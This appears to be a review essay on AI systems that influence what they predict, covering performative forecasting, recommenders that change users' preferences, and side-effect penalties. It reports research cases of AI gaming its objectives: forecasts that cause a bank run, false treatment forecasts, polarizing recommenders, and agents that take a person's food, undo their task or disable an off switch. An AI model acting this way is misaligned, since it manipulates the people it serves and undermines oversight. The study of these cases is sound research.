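Most forecasters have only partial influence. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models an event whose probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. If the probability starts at 0.7 and moves a quarter of the way, an honest forecast of 0.7 leaves it unchanged, and the expected loss is 0.21. By Chan's formula, the best forecast is 0.8, which raises the true probability to 0.725 and lowers the expected loss to 0.205. The forecaster exaggerates because making the event more predictable reduces the loss by more than the small forecast error adds.

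The direction of the exaggeration depends on how people respond. Chan also models the opposite case, in which a confident forecast makes the event less certain. For example, supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win may stay home. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy then does better with forecasts closer to 0.5 than the truth.

### Paying forecasters for honesty

A scoring rule scores a forecast against the outcome. It is strictly proper if a forecaster can get the highest expected score only by reporting their true belief. Negative squared error is an example. But the usual proofs assume that forecasts don't influence outcomes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that when forecasts do influence outcomes, there are cases for every strictly proper rule where an honest forecast doesn't get the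 highest expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond, the forecast with the highest expected score almost never matches the probability it brings about, unless it is at an extreme such as 0 or 1. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the highest-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10.

One of their examples is a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-fulfilling, with expected losses of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09 under squared error. Forecasting that a run is certain has the lowest expected loss, 0.054, because the chance of a run then rises to 94.6%. The best reassuring forecast, a chance of about 3%, has an expected loss of about 0.078. An AI that optimized only for accuracy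 would therefore announce the run and largely cause it.

For events with two outcomes, a scoring rule can be designed to bring the best forecast as close to honesty as the designer likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast. However, the stakes become extremely uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds but a few cents near one half. They prove that every rule that achieves such honesty has this kind of problem. With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. Even an honest forecaster can still prefer one self-fulfilling forecast to another.

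Oesterheld and colleagues also discuss a way to avoid rewarding influence. The forecaster takes the current probabilities as given, chooses the best forecast for them, and repeats this as the probabilities change. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts at 30% and always moves to the latest true probability ends up at 10%, while one that starts at 70% ends up at 90%. Both final forecasts are honest, and neither forecaster chose its answer to gain certainty, but whether the bank is likely to survive still depends on the starting forecast.

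### Forecasts that depend on what people decide

In October 2025, Boeken and colleagues proposed asking for conditional forecasts. A forecast of Covid-19 cases may lead a government to impose social distancing, which makes the forecast wrong. The forecaster can instead predict how many cases there will be with distancing and without it. Each of these predictions has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the forecast, as long as the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision and nothing else affects both the decision and the cases.

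Conditional forecasts make a correct answer possible, but a forecaster can still get a lower expected error by giving a false one. Suppose a hospital chooses between two treatments, one that works half the time and one that works a quarter of the time. (The probabilities are from an example by Boeken and colleagues, and the hospital is added for illustration.) If both forecasts are accurate, the hospital picks the better treatment, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives the better treatment only a 20% chance of working, the hospital picks the worse one. The forecast for that treatment is correct, and the expected squared error is only about 0.19. Nobody discovers the false forecast, because nobody gets the better treatment. The forecaster's error is lower because the worse treatment's outcomes are easier to predict, but the patients' chance of success is halved.

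Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this kind of manipulation in general, and they offer two remedies. One is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. In the hospital example, a forecaster rewarded for successful treatments has an incentive to recommend the better one. The bonus must be too small to make recommending the worse treatment worthwhile, so the hospital needs to know roughly how much better one treatment is than the other. It must also be able to measure success and choose whichever treatment has the better forecast.

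The other remedy is to stop penalizing the forecaster for uncertainty that it can't remove. The person who pays the forecaster estimates p(1 − p) from repeated outcomes and subtracts it from the loss, which leaves only the error (p − q)². An honest forecast of 0.5 then scores as well as an honest forecast of 0.9. The estimate requires at least two outcomes for each condition, such as each treatment, under the same forecast. The subtraction removes the reward for lying about the better treatment, but it doesn't punish the lie if nobody receives that treatment.

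The same subtraction would only partly help with the driver scores. Subtracting the noise from the error leaves 5.5 − 4 = 1.5 before nudging and 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 afterwards. The platform no longer gains from making drivers more alike, but it still gains from moving their average towards a biased forecast.

### Do platforms seek guaranteed outcomes?

The best-known claim that companies already do something like this comes from Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Her account begins with a 2003 Google patent which, according to The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism*, proposed using the data people leave behind to target advertising. Zuboff argues that platforms now turn such data into "prediction products" and sell them to other businesses. Buyers prefer certainty to probability, and La Vie des idées' *Surveil and Predict* describes her argument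 that the surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it. One example is Pokémon Go, a mobile game that encouraged players to visit particular places. Zuboff concludes that platforms are moving closer to "guaranteed outcomes". The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made a related claim about recommender systems.

The online essay *shoshana zuboff* reports that some critics argue Zuboff overstates how new these practices are, since capitalism has always looked for new things to turn into commodities, and that the book pays too little attention to labour and class. These objections concern other parts of the book and don't settle whether platforms try to make people predictable.

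Hardt and colleagues' work on competition is a more direct challenge. In their model, people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision from a firm, such as a better ranking for their videos. A monopoly can have a lot of performative power, and more if it can tailor its decisions to each person. But when two firms offer perfect substitutes and people always choose the better offer, each firm's power falls to zero. This suggests that a platform's ability to guarantee outcomes depends on how easily people can leave. Real users may find leaving much harder than the model assumes, because their friends or customers are on the platform.

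Zuboff's argument also treats certainty and profit as nearly the same goal, but they can conflict. Suppose a user has a 50% chance of clicking on an advertisement. Raising the chance to 90% or lowering it to 10% would make the user more predictable by the same amount, but raising it gains the platform clicks and lowering it loses them. A platform paid per click would only raise the chance, and would do so even if it had no interest in prediction. Pokémon Go fits this simpler explanation too, because a business that wants visitors gains from each visit whether or not anyone predicted it.

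Researchers have measured how strongly platforms can steer people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an experiment in which a browser extension changed the order of search results. Consistently moving the top result down changed its traffic by as much as 66%. They use this figure to estimate how much of a rival shopping site's traffic Google could influence. If 80% of the site's search referrals come from Google, 70% of those arrive while the site is in the top two results, and the effect is a fifth smaller than the maximum, the answer is

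0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%.

The 66% was measured, but the 30% depends on assumed shares. The General Court of the European Union also found that Google had used such power by favouring its own comparison shopping service in its search results and pushing rivals down.

In that case Google steered people towards its own service rather than towards whatever it had predicted they would do. A platform that pursued accuracy for its own sake would sometimes discourage people from clicking because it had predicted that they wouldn't, even though this cost it money. Neither the search experiment nor the Google case shows this kind of predict-then-modify behaviour.

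## Recommenders and users who become easier to satisfy

A platform paid per click gains from users whose clicks are easy to win. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping AI under control, Stuart Russell discusses recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, films or products a person sees. He argues that a recommender designed to maximize clicks can get more of them by changing its users' preferences than by just looking for items they like. The changes make users more predictable, so the recommender can show them items they are likely to click on. He says people with extreme political views are especially predictable in this way, and that the consequences include the resurgence of fascism.

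For the claim to be true, recommenders would have to cause preference shift, a change in what users want that results from what the system shows them. They would also have to gain from this shift because it makes users easier to satisfy.

### Narrower tastes raise the average

Suppose a news app shows one story per visit. On each visit a user wants either politics or sport, and clicks only if the story matches. If the user is equally likely to want either, any choice of story gets a click on half of visits on average. If the user wants politics 90% of the time, always showing politics gets a click on 90% of visits. An app that maximizes average clicks therefore gains 0.4 clicks per visit by shifting an evenly divided user to a 90% preference for one topic, even if its objective includes no risk aversion.

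A variance penalty adds to the recommender's incentive to make users easier to satisfy. A click with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the variance per visit from 0.25 to 0.09. With a penalty weight of λ, the mean-variance score rises from 0.5 − 0.25λ to 0.9 − 0.09λ, a gain of 0.4 + 0.16λ. When λ = 1, risk aversion accounts for 0.16 of the total gain of 0.56.

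With more topics, the penalty can instead favor leaving a user's tastes unchanged. A user who likes ten topics equally gives the app a click rate of 0.1 at best, with a variance of 0.09. Raising that user's interest in one topic to 0.5 gains 0.4 clicks per visit but increases the variance to 0.25, so an app with λ above 2.5 scores higher if it leaves the user's tastes alone. Raising the interest to 0.9 returns the variance to 0.09, so the penalty does not count against that larger change. Where people ignore most of what they see, a variance penalty may therefore discourage small steps towards narrower tastes.

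The app also has gentler options. It could hedge by showing both topics, if it has room for two stories, or ask the user to choose from a menu. Either would bring the click rate of the user with two topics close to 1, so the app would gain almost nothing by changing what the user wants.

### When training reveals the incentive

A system acts on such an incentive only if its training can detect the benefit. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it didn't exist, and revealed if the learner responds to it. They built two small tests to check whether a training method hides or reveals such incentives.

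In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best honest prediction is zero for each. But if its prediction for the first number exceeds 0.5, the second number has no variance in the next round. This false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the program's average squared error, then removes the error from the second number's variance a round later. If that variance is above 0.25, a program that looks ahead should give the false prediction. In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns 0.5 more now but 1 less in the next round, so an agent that cares only about the current round should defect.

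Programs with ordinary training almost always ignored the later benefit. Adding population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, changed the results. Learners in large populations often gave the false prediction, or cooperated with their future selves, although their scoring had not changed. A learner whose earlier choices had made its task easier got a better score, so the procedure copied that learner.

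Even without populations, setting the weight on future rewards to zero did not reliably make an agent short-sighted. In three of five runs, an agent trained this way with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings, still cooperated 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the higher reward that follows earlier cooperation. Q-learning then attributed that reward to the current move.

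Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender scored on how well it predicted clicks. Each time it showed a type of user a topic at the top of the page, that type became more interested in the topic. Users also visited more often if the top article interested them, and less often if it didn't. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Population-based training raised accuracy sooner than ordinary training and changed both the user base and the users' interests faster. When recommenders with the same accuracy were compared, population-based training caused more change only above 60% accuracy, so a recommender apparently has to predict fairly well before it can raise its accuracy by changing its users.

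Krueger and colleagues stress that the drift is built into the simulation, and the experiment tests only whether the training method speeds it up. The simulation also shows that a user base can become homogeneous without anyone changing their mind, because the users the recommender predicts badly leave. This is closer to withdrawing from those users than to constraining them, since the recommender no longer serves them.

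### Polarizing users to win later clicks

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) study a recommender that does plan ahead. In their causal influence diagram, recommendations can affect the user's opinions, which the recommender can't observe, and those opinions can affect later clicks and the reward. The recommender may therefore gain by changing opinions, which they call user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes some recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations did not affect opinions.

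In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a Q-learning recommender picks 30 political posts for a user, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans base this rule on field research about polarization, though they simplify it a great deal.

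The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the posts, it tried different sources to identify the user's side. In the second quarter, it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, which few users clicked on. In the second half, it showed posts from the user's own side, which drew the extra clicks. It used this strategy on both left-wing and right-wing users, including some whose starting opinions had not appeared in training. It did not use it on centrists, because nothing it could show them would raise their click rate.

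Showing a strong left user only left-wing posts would bring 0.4 × 30 = 12 clicks on average. If the user reached the 75% limit by the halfway point, the second half alone would bring 11.25 clicks, and the first half would add a few more. A simple recommender that chose sources at random for ten posts, then stuck with whichever had the best click rate so far, got about as many clicks as the trained one. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming because training repeatedly produced the harmful strategy even though a safer one got nearly as many clicks. The result is also mildly encouraging, since a designer who ruled out the harmful strategy would lose few clicks.

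The recommender in this simulation optimizes for more clicks, and steadier clicks are a small by-product. When a user's click rate nearly doubles, from 40% to 75%, the variance per post falls only from 0.24 to 0.19. Polarization also makes users on each side more alike, but it moves the two sides further apart, so the population as a whole does not become more alike.

### Moving users to where they choose more consistently

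The simulation closest to Russell's claim is in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-authored. It represents a user's taste as a direction on a circle, with every user starting near 130°. Users tend to pick the items that best suit their taste, but with some randomness, which is lowest when their taste is near 80° or, especially, 270°. A recommender can therefore satisfy users more reliably if it moves their tastes to either direction. Users partly help it do this, because they shift towards tastes that they expect it to serve well.

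The researchers compared a recommender that maximizes immediate engagement with one that uses reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the whole series of recommendations. They also trained a version of each with a penalty on preference shift. The table shows total engagement per user, then how the same chosen items rate under the user's initial tastes and under the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations.

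| Recommender | Engagement | By the user's initial tastes | By tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender drove nearly everyone to the same region of the circle. It had the highest engagement, but its users' later choices were worthless when judged by their original tastes. The short-horizon recommender moved people in the same direction, though less strongly.

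This objective contains no penalty for variance. Less random users yield higher average engagement, as in the example with two topics. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that the incentive would appear, and they say that real settings may not have this property. The result shows what a long-horizon recommender can learn if some tastes are easier to serve than others, but not how often that is the case.

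### Changing users without planning to

A recommender can also make people more alike when its designers have assumed that tastes never change. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a contextual bandit, a common type of program that learns from the response to each recommendation and does not plan ahead. It keeps an estimate θ of the user's tastes and recommends an item with attributes w with a probability proportional to

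e^(a·w·θ),

where w·θ is the predicted rating. With a = 0 the program explores, choosing items at random, and with a very large a it exploits what it has learned by always choosing the item with the best predicted rating. Meanwhile the user's true tastes, ψ, move a little towards each recommended item:

new ψ = ψ + b·(w − ψ).

The step size b shrinks over time, because people's early experiences shape their tastes most.

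If a is small, everyone's tastes end up at the same point, wherever they began. At a = 0, that point is the average of all the available items. If a is large, each user comes to prefer the item that the program keeps recommending, and users split into groups with different favourites. The change can be abrupt. In one example with three items, three users with different initial tastes ended up with the same tastes when a was 7, but with different tastes when a was 8.

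So exploration produces people with mixed tastes who resemble one another, while exploitation produces people with narrow tastes who differ between groups. A setting that reduces narrowing therefore increases homogenization, and vice versa.

A recommender with little data on a user can also make that user's tastes more like someone else's. In another example, two users had nearly identical profiles. When one accounted for 49% of visits and the other for 2%, the program couldn't distinguish them and gave them similar recommendations, and their tastes became the same. When both visited often, the program learned the difference and their tastes stayed distinct. The uncertainty was reducible, but the rare visitor's tastes changed before the program could learn them.

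In a simulation with 100 users, about 70 came to share a favourite item. When the researchers changed the program's description of users to one that meets their mathematical condition for learning everyone's tastes correctly, all 100 ended up with the same favourite. Accurate predictions are poor evidence that a recommender models its users well, since the predictions can also be accurate because the users have become simpler.

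The four sets of simulations depend on long-horizon planning to very different degrees:

| Simulation | Does the recommender plan ahead? | One user's tastes | Users compared with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | No, but population-based training can have a similar effect | Interest grows in whatever is at the top | One type usually remains |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Yes | Stronger preference for one side | The two sides move apart |
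| Carroll and colleagues, long horizon | Yes | Strong shift towards more consistent choices | Most gather in one region |
| Carroll and colleagues, short horizon | No | The same shift, but weaker | The same, but weaker |
| Lankireddy and colleagues, mostly exploring | No | A mixture of all items | All become alike |
| Lankireddy and colleagues, mostly exploiting | No | One favourite item | Separate groups |

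Planning ahead gives a recommender an incentive to change people, and it made the change larger in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. But people also change under recommenders without that incentive. Every recommender in the table either maximizes an average or predicts responses as accurately as it can, and none has a variance penalty.

### What happens to real users

Some large platforms use long-horizon methods. Carroll and colleagues mention work at YouTube and Meta that significantly improved performance. This meets one condition for Russell's claim, but it doesn't show that the systems have changed what anyone wants.

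*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, 2020) reports the clearest field evidence on narrowing, from a randomized experiment on Spotify. Some users got podcast recommendations based on the music they listened to, and others got podcasts that were popular in their demographic group. Both kinds of recommendation were meant only to get people to listen to more podcasts. Personalized recommendations lowered the diversity of the average person's podcast listening by 11.51%, but raised the diversity of listening across all users by 5.96%, as users' listening became less alike.

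*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study of online sales that found nearly the reverse. The study tested two versions of collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar customers have bought. Both led individual customers to buy a wider range of products but made sales as a whole less diverse, because customers bought the same products as one another. A third recommender, which only showed people products they had recently looked at, had no effect on the range that individuals bought but still made overall sales less diverse.

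An invented example with four people shows how these opposite results can arise:

| What the four people consume | Titles per person | Titles across all four |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone listens to the same two popular podcasts | 2 | 2 |
| Each listens to one podcast that suits them | 1 | 4 |
| Each buys a different book | 1 | 4 |
| Everyone buys the same two recommended books | 2 | 2 |

Going from the popular podcasts to the personal ones resembles the Spotify result, and going from the different books to the recommended ones resembles the sales result. The result therefore depends heavily on the comparison group. Spotify's other users also got recommendations, and a list of popular podcasts pushes people towards the same few shows. The 5.96% is the difference between two ways of recommending, so we can't tell from it whether listeners would be more or less alike without any recommendations.

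Recommendations change what people do. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, estimates that recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that they watch it. The estimate comes from a statistical model, which the researchers checked against an experiment that randomly made some categories more or less prominent. A platform with that much influence over viewing could in principle steer its users, though changing what people watch today does not necessarily change what they like.

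A preregistered experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, suggests that people who trust recommendations may also become easier to satisfy because they know more, without any change in their tastes. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports that people were more likely to watch a film if it was recommended to them than if they merely saw it listed. Recommendations also changed what people believed about the films and led them to look for more information. People were more likely to watch a film if they expected it to be good, and if they were less uncertain about how good it was.

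The Spotify result allows a similar reading. Personalized recommendations may have narrowed people's listening by changing their tastes, or they may just have helped people find the few podcasts they already would have liked. To test this, researchers could stop the recommendations, offer everyone the same wide choice and see whether the narrower habits last. Even if they did, people's tastes might not have changed, since people also remember what they have discovered.

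Russell has been more cautious about the evidence elsewhere than the book's language suggests. In an interview published by the World Economic Forum, he was asked how AI drives polarization and said that we don't know, because the facts are locked away inside the social media companies. The field results above are consistent with that answer. They show that recommendations influence consumption and can narrow it, but not that a recommender has benefited from making its users' preferences more predictable.

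### Short horizons and frozen tastes

One remedy is to stop recommenders from planning ahead, which removes their reason to sacrifice clicks now in order to polarize a user for later. That was the core of the strategy Kasirzadeh and Evans found. But Krueger and colleagues showed in tests that a designer can accidentally bring the incentive back by changing the training method. They tried to prevent this with context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the same environment so that a learner that makes one copy easier leaves the benefit to another. This mostly worked in the two small tests, although with ten learners and very frequent copying, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the simulated news recommender.

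Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest splitting the recommender into several models. The model representing the user's engagement would not plan ahead, but models representing creators or society at large could. They have not tested the idea, and a model that plans ahead on behalf of creators could still gain by shifting users' tastes towards those creators' work.

Another approach, proposed by Everitt and colleagues, is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a model of the original user predicts. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model goes out of date. If someone became interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the recommender, it would still show them little about politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans also argue that several remedies for agents that tamper with their own reward function won't work for recommenders. Those remedies require that the user's hidden opinions not affect what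 the agent observes next, but a recommender needs that influence to learn from clicks.

Carroll and colleagues' penalty tries to allow for natural change. Before deployment, designers train a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then define some developments as "safe". The penalty is larger the less the items people choose would have appealed to them if their tastes had developed safely. The penalized versions in the table used two standards for safety, the user's initial tastes and the tastes that would have developed under random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues call this a "risk-averse" choice, but the caution is about which changes in people might be harmful. The penalty doesn't depend on the spread of the recommender's returns.

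In the simulation, the penalty kept people's tastes much closer to both standards. It also cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is more than the "slight" loss Carroll and colleagues describe. With the penalty, a company that planned ahead to increase engagement would get less of it than the simple short-horizon recommender did.

The method still worked fairly well when the researchers trained the recommender on a learned model of users instead of the true one. Its total score, which adds engagement to the two other scores, was 15.52, compared with 16.05 with the true model. The learned model overestimated the total for the unpenalized long-horizon recommender (8.91, when the true figure was 6.33) but still ranked the recommenders correctly. It is uncertain whether it would rank them correctly with real people, because the method needs a good account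 of how people choose and enough varied data to learn how they change.

The choice of a safe standard raises a deeper problem. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a recommender scored only against people's initial tastes would gain by keeping those tastes fixed, so a rule meant to protect users would again reward constraining them. Krueger and colleagues point out in a footnote that having no incentive to change people differs from having an incentive to keep them the same. They often prefer to give a system no incentive either way, because people also change their minds when they hear a good argument.

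Random recommendations are meant to provide a baseline for how people would change if nobody were steering them. But they still depend on what is available, so a catalogue full of one kind of item will pull people towards it. In Lankireddy and colleagues' model, random recommendations eventually give every user the same tastes. Under this baseline, a recommender in that model would be rewarded for making everyone alike and penalized for helping someone keep an unusual taste. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users react differently, so the problem doesn't appear in their results. Side-effect penalties, the next group of methods, also require such a baseline.

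### Which changes do people want?

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that no baseline of this kind can settle the matter. When a recommender changes people's tastes, some may welcome a change that others don't. To tell which, a designer has to know people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, and so would benefit from a cooking site that brought about the change. A penalty on preference shift would count that change as harm unless the designers had listed it as safe.

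People also care how their preferences change. The same change in taste may feel like self-development if they sought it out and like manipulation if a company caused it. Ashton and Franklin therefore propose that a recommender should ask for users' consent before showing them something likely to change their tastes, much as film ratings warn people about a film's content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred. Someone listed as loving 1970s musicals because of a few evenings' viewing could then mark those evenings as an exception.

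This proposal replaces constraints with questions, but asking is harder here than in the car example. A person knows whether they plan to leave at five or six, but they may not know whether they would be glad to have become a different kind of viewer. The recommender also has to predict that change before it can describe it to them. Constant questions might put people off, too.

Ashton and Franklin accept that requiring consent would make manipulation harder but not impossible. Meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary tastes, but they can also change, so a recommender that needed permission could gain by changing what its users are willing to permit. Ashton and Franklin leave open how easily it could do that.

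## Side-effect penalties that lead an agent to interfere with people

Carroll and colleagues' penalty compared users' tastes with how those tastes would otherwise have developed. Side-effect penalties apply the same idea to everything an agent might change. A designer can easily reward a robot for carrying a box across a room, but can't list every object that it should leave intact on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a general penalty for changing the world:

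r − β·d(s; s′).

Here r is the task reward, s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, a robot walks around a vase in its path because the detour loses it little reward, but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

A side-effect penalty differs from risk aversion because it doesn't depend on the spread of returns. A robot that breaks the same vase on every run receives the penalty every time, even though its returns don't vary.

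### The person who is about to eat

Krakovna and colleagues built a small game to show how a side-effect penalty can lead an agent to interfere with people. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and the trip takes the same number of steps whether or not the agent moves the dish off the belt on the way.

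Their measure of departure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can reach x from s with certainty and 0 if it can't reach x at all. A discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.

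A simplified version of the game shows how the penalty works. Suppose the dish can be on the belt, set aside or eaten, and the agent can put a dish back after setting it aside. Ignore delays and the agent's own position, so there are only three states. If the baseline is the starting state, the calculation goes as follows:

1. At the start the dish is on the belt, and all three states are reachable.
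2. If the person eats, only "eaten" is reachable. Two of the three states are lost, so the penalty is β·2/3.
3. If the agent sets the dish aside, all three states stay reachable and the penalty is zero.
4. The task reward is 50 either way, so any β above zero makes taking the food away the better choice.

The person in this game is perfectly predictable. The agent still gains by stopping them from eating, because eating can't be undone and the formula penalizes the agent for lost possibilities no matter who caused the loss.

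The researchers trained simple learning agents on the full game and scored them from 0 (taking the food) to 1 (leaving it alone). Agents without a penalty scored 0.8. Agents penalized using relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0, even at the best of eight values of β between 0.1 and 300. The penalty caused the interference, and setting β to zero would remove most of it.

A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, didn't lead to interference. But that was because the agent could never get back to the starting state in this game, so the penalty was always at its maximum and didn't affect what the agent did.

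### Three baselines and what they cost

The agent stops taking the food if the baseline already includes the meal. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines:

| Baseline | What the current state is compared with | Does the agent take the food? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Yes | Irreversible things that people do count as damage |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | No | The agent may undo the useful result of its task |
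| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its last action | No | The agent has no reason to prevent delayed harm that it has already set in motion |

With either inaction baseline, the person also eats in the comparison world, so the agent is not penalized for letting them eat. Agents with these baselines scored close to 1. A cautious objective of this kind therefore counts people's free acts as damage unless its baseline includes them.

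The inaction baseline causes a problem in a second game, in which the belt carries a vase that will break at the end. The agent earns 50 for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that undoing a change long afterwards can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on it.

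Stepwise inaction removes the incentive for offsetting, because a vase that the agent has saved becomes part of the next baseline. But harm that is already on its way becomes part of the baseline too. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, 2020) gives the example of a car on a straight road. Once the car has accelerated, it will run a red light and hit a pedestrian unless it brakes. If the penalty covers predicted effects, the car is penalized for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. After that, the collision is the default, so driving on adds no penalty, and braking would probably incur one.

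Vika prefers to measure side effects against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, and to keep giving the task reward for as long as the task stays done, so that the agent has a reason not to undo it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that this continuing reward gives the agent a reason to prevent people from shutting it down. They also note that doing nothing is a poor standard of safety for some tasks, such as driving on a motorway.

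Even a baseline that removes the reason to interfere may not discourage interference. In the simplified sushi game with the inaction baseline, "eaten" is the only state reachable by default. That state stays reachable if the agent sets the dish aside, so the agent incurs no penalty for doing so. It is therefore indifferent between taking the dish and leaving it, and it would take the dish if crossing the belt made its path slightly shorter.

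If the penalty counted gains in reachability as well as losses, the penalty for setting the dish aside would be β·2/3. The same difference appeared in the 2018 experiments, in a game with an off switch. Agents with the inaction baseline disabled the switch to finish their task when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it also counted gains. However, counting gains also discourages an agent from making improvements that people want.

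### A formal definition of interference

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later. They add a reward for possible future tasks, which is larger the sooner the agent could complete them from its current state. An agent that breaks a vase loses the reward for every future task that involves the vase.

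To define interference, they choose a baseline policy π′, such as doing nothing, and set the task reward to zero. Let W_π(s₀) be the total future-task reward that the agent expects from the starting state s₀ under policy π. The reward creates an interference incentive if some policy π satisfies

W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀).

In other words, an agent with no job to do could still gain by departing from the default.

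Their main example has two states, which can stand for a dish that is waiting (0) and one that the person has eaten (1). If the agent does nothing, the world moves from 0 to 1 and can't return. If it intervenes, the world stays at 0, from which both states remain reachable. F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities that the future task requires each state, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. An agent that always intervenes does better than one that does nothing exactly when

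F(0) > (1 − γ)·F(1).

With γ = 0.99, doing nothing is the better policy only if the future task is more than 100 times as likely to require an eaten dish as a waiting one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore state that most distributions of future tasks create an incentive to interfere, but they prove this only for this two-state world.

Their correction uses an imaginary second agent that starts from wherever the baseline policy would have led. The real agent gets credit for a future task only if both agents can complete it, so it gains nothing by preserving a task that would have become impossible anyway. They prove that with this correction, in a world without randomness, no policy earns more future-task reward than the baseline policy.

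In the sushi game, agents that computed the future-task reward exactly took the food every time without the correction and never with it. Agents that estimated the reward with a neural network took it in 64% of games without the correction and 5% with it. In four other games involving vases and boxes, the correction didn't increase the number of side effects.

### When people are unpredictable, the incentive returns

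The proof doesn't cover people whose behaviour varies. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want the agent to let the accident happen on those occasions, but not to break the vase when the person wouldn't have. To do that, it must compare its effects with what the person would have done on that particular occasion.

Their algorithm instead simulates the default separately, so the simulated person may have an accident when the real one doesn't. A simplified calculation shows how this rewards interference. Let p be the probability of an accident, ignore delays, and consider a future task that requires an intact vase. The agent gets credit only if the vase is intact both in its own world and in the simulated one. If it leaves the person alone, the probability of this is (1 − p)². If it keeps the person out of the room, its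 own vase is always intact and the probability is 1 − p. By keeping the person out, it therefore gains

(1 − p) − (1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

This equals the human term in the variance of returns when Δ is 1, even though the objective does not penalize variance. The gain is 0.09 for the clumsy visitor, peaks at 0.25 when the chance of an accident is 50%, and is zero for someone who always or never breaks the vase. So in this case the agent gains by constraining people only because they are unpredictable.

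If the simulated person had accidents on the same occasions as the real one, both policies would score 1 − p and the incentive would disappear. A programmer can arrange this in a game by reusing random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do it elsewhere.

Lindner and colleagues also discuss comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of particular sequences of events. Keeping the clumsy visitor out would lower the probability of a broken vase from 10% to zero, so the agent would be penalized. However, an agent that kept the visitor out and broke the vase itself one time in ten would match the default probabilities and avoid the penalty. As of 2021, they knew of no penalty that used this idea.

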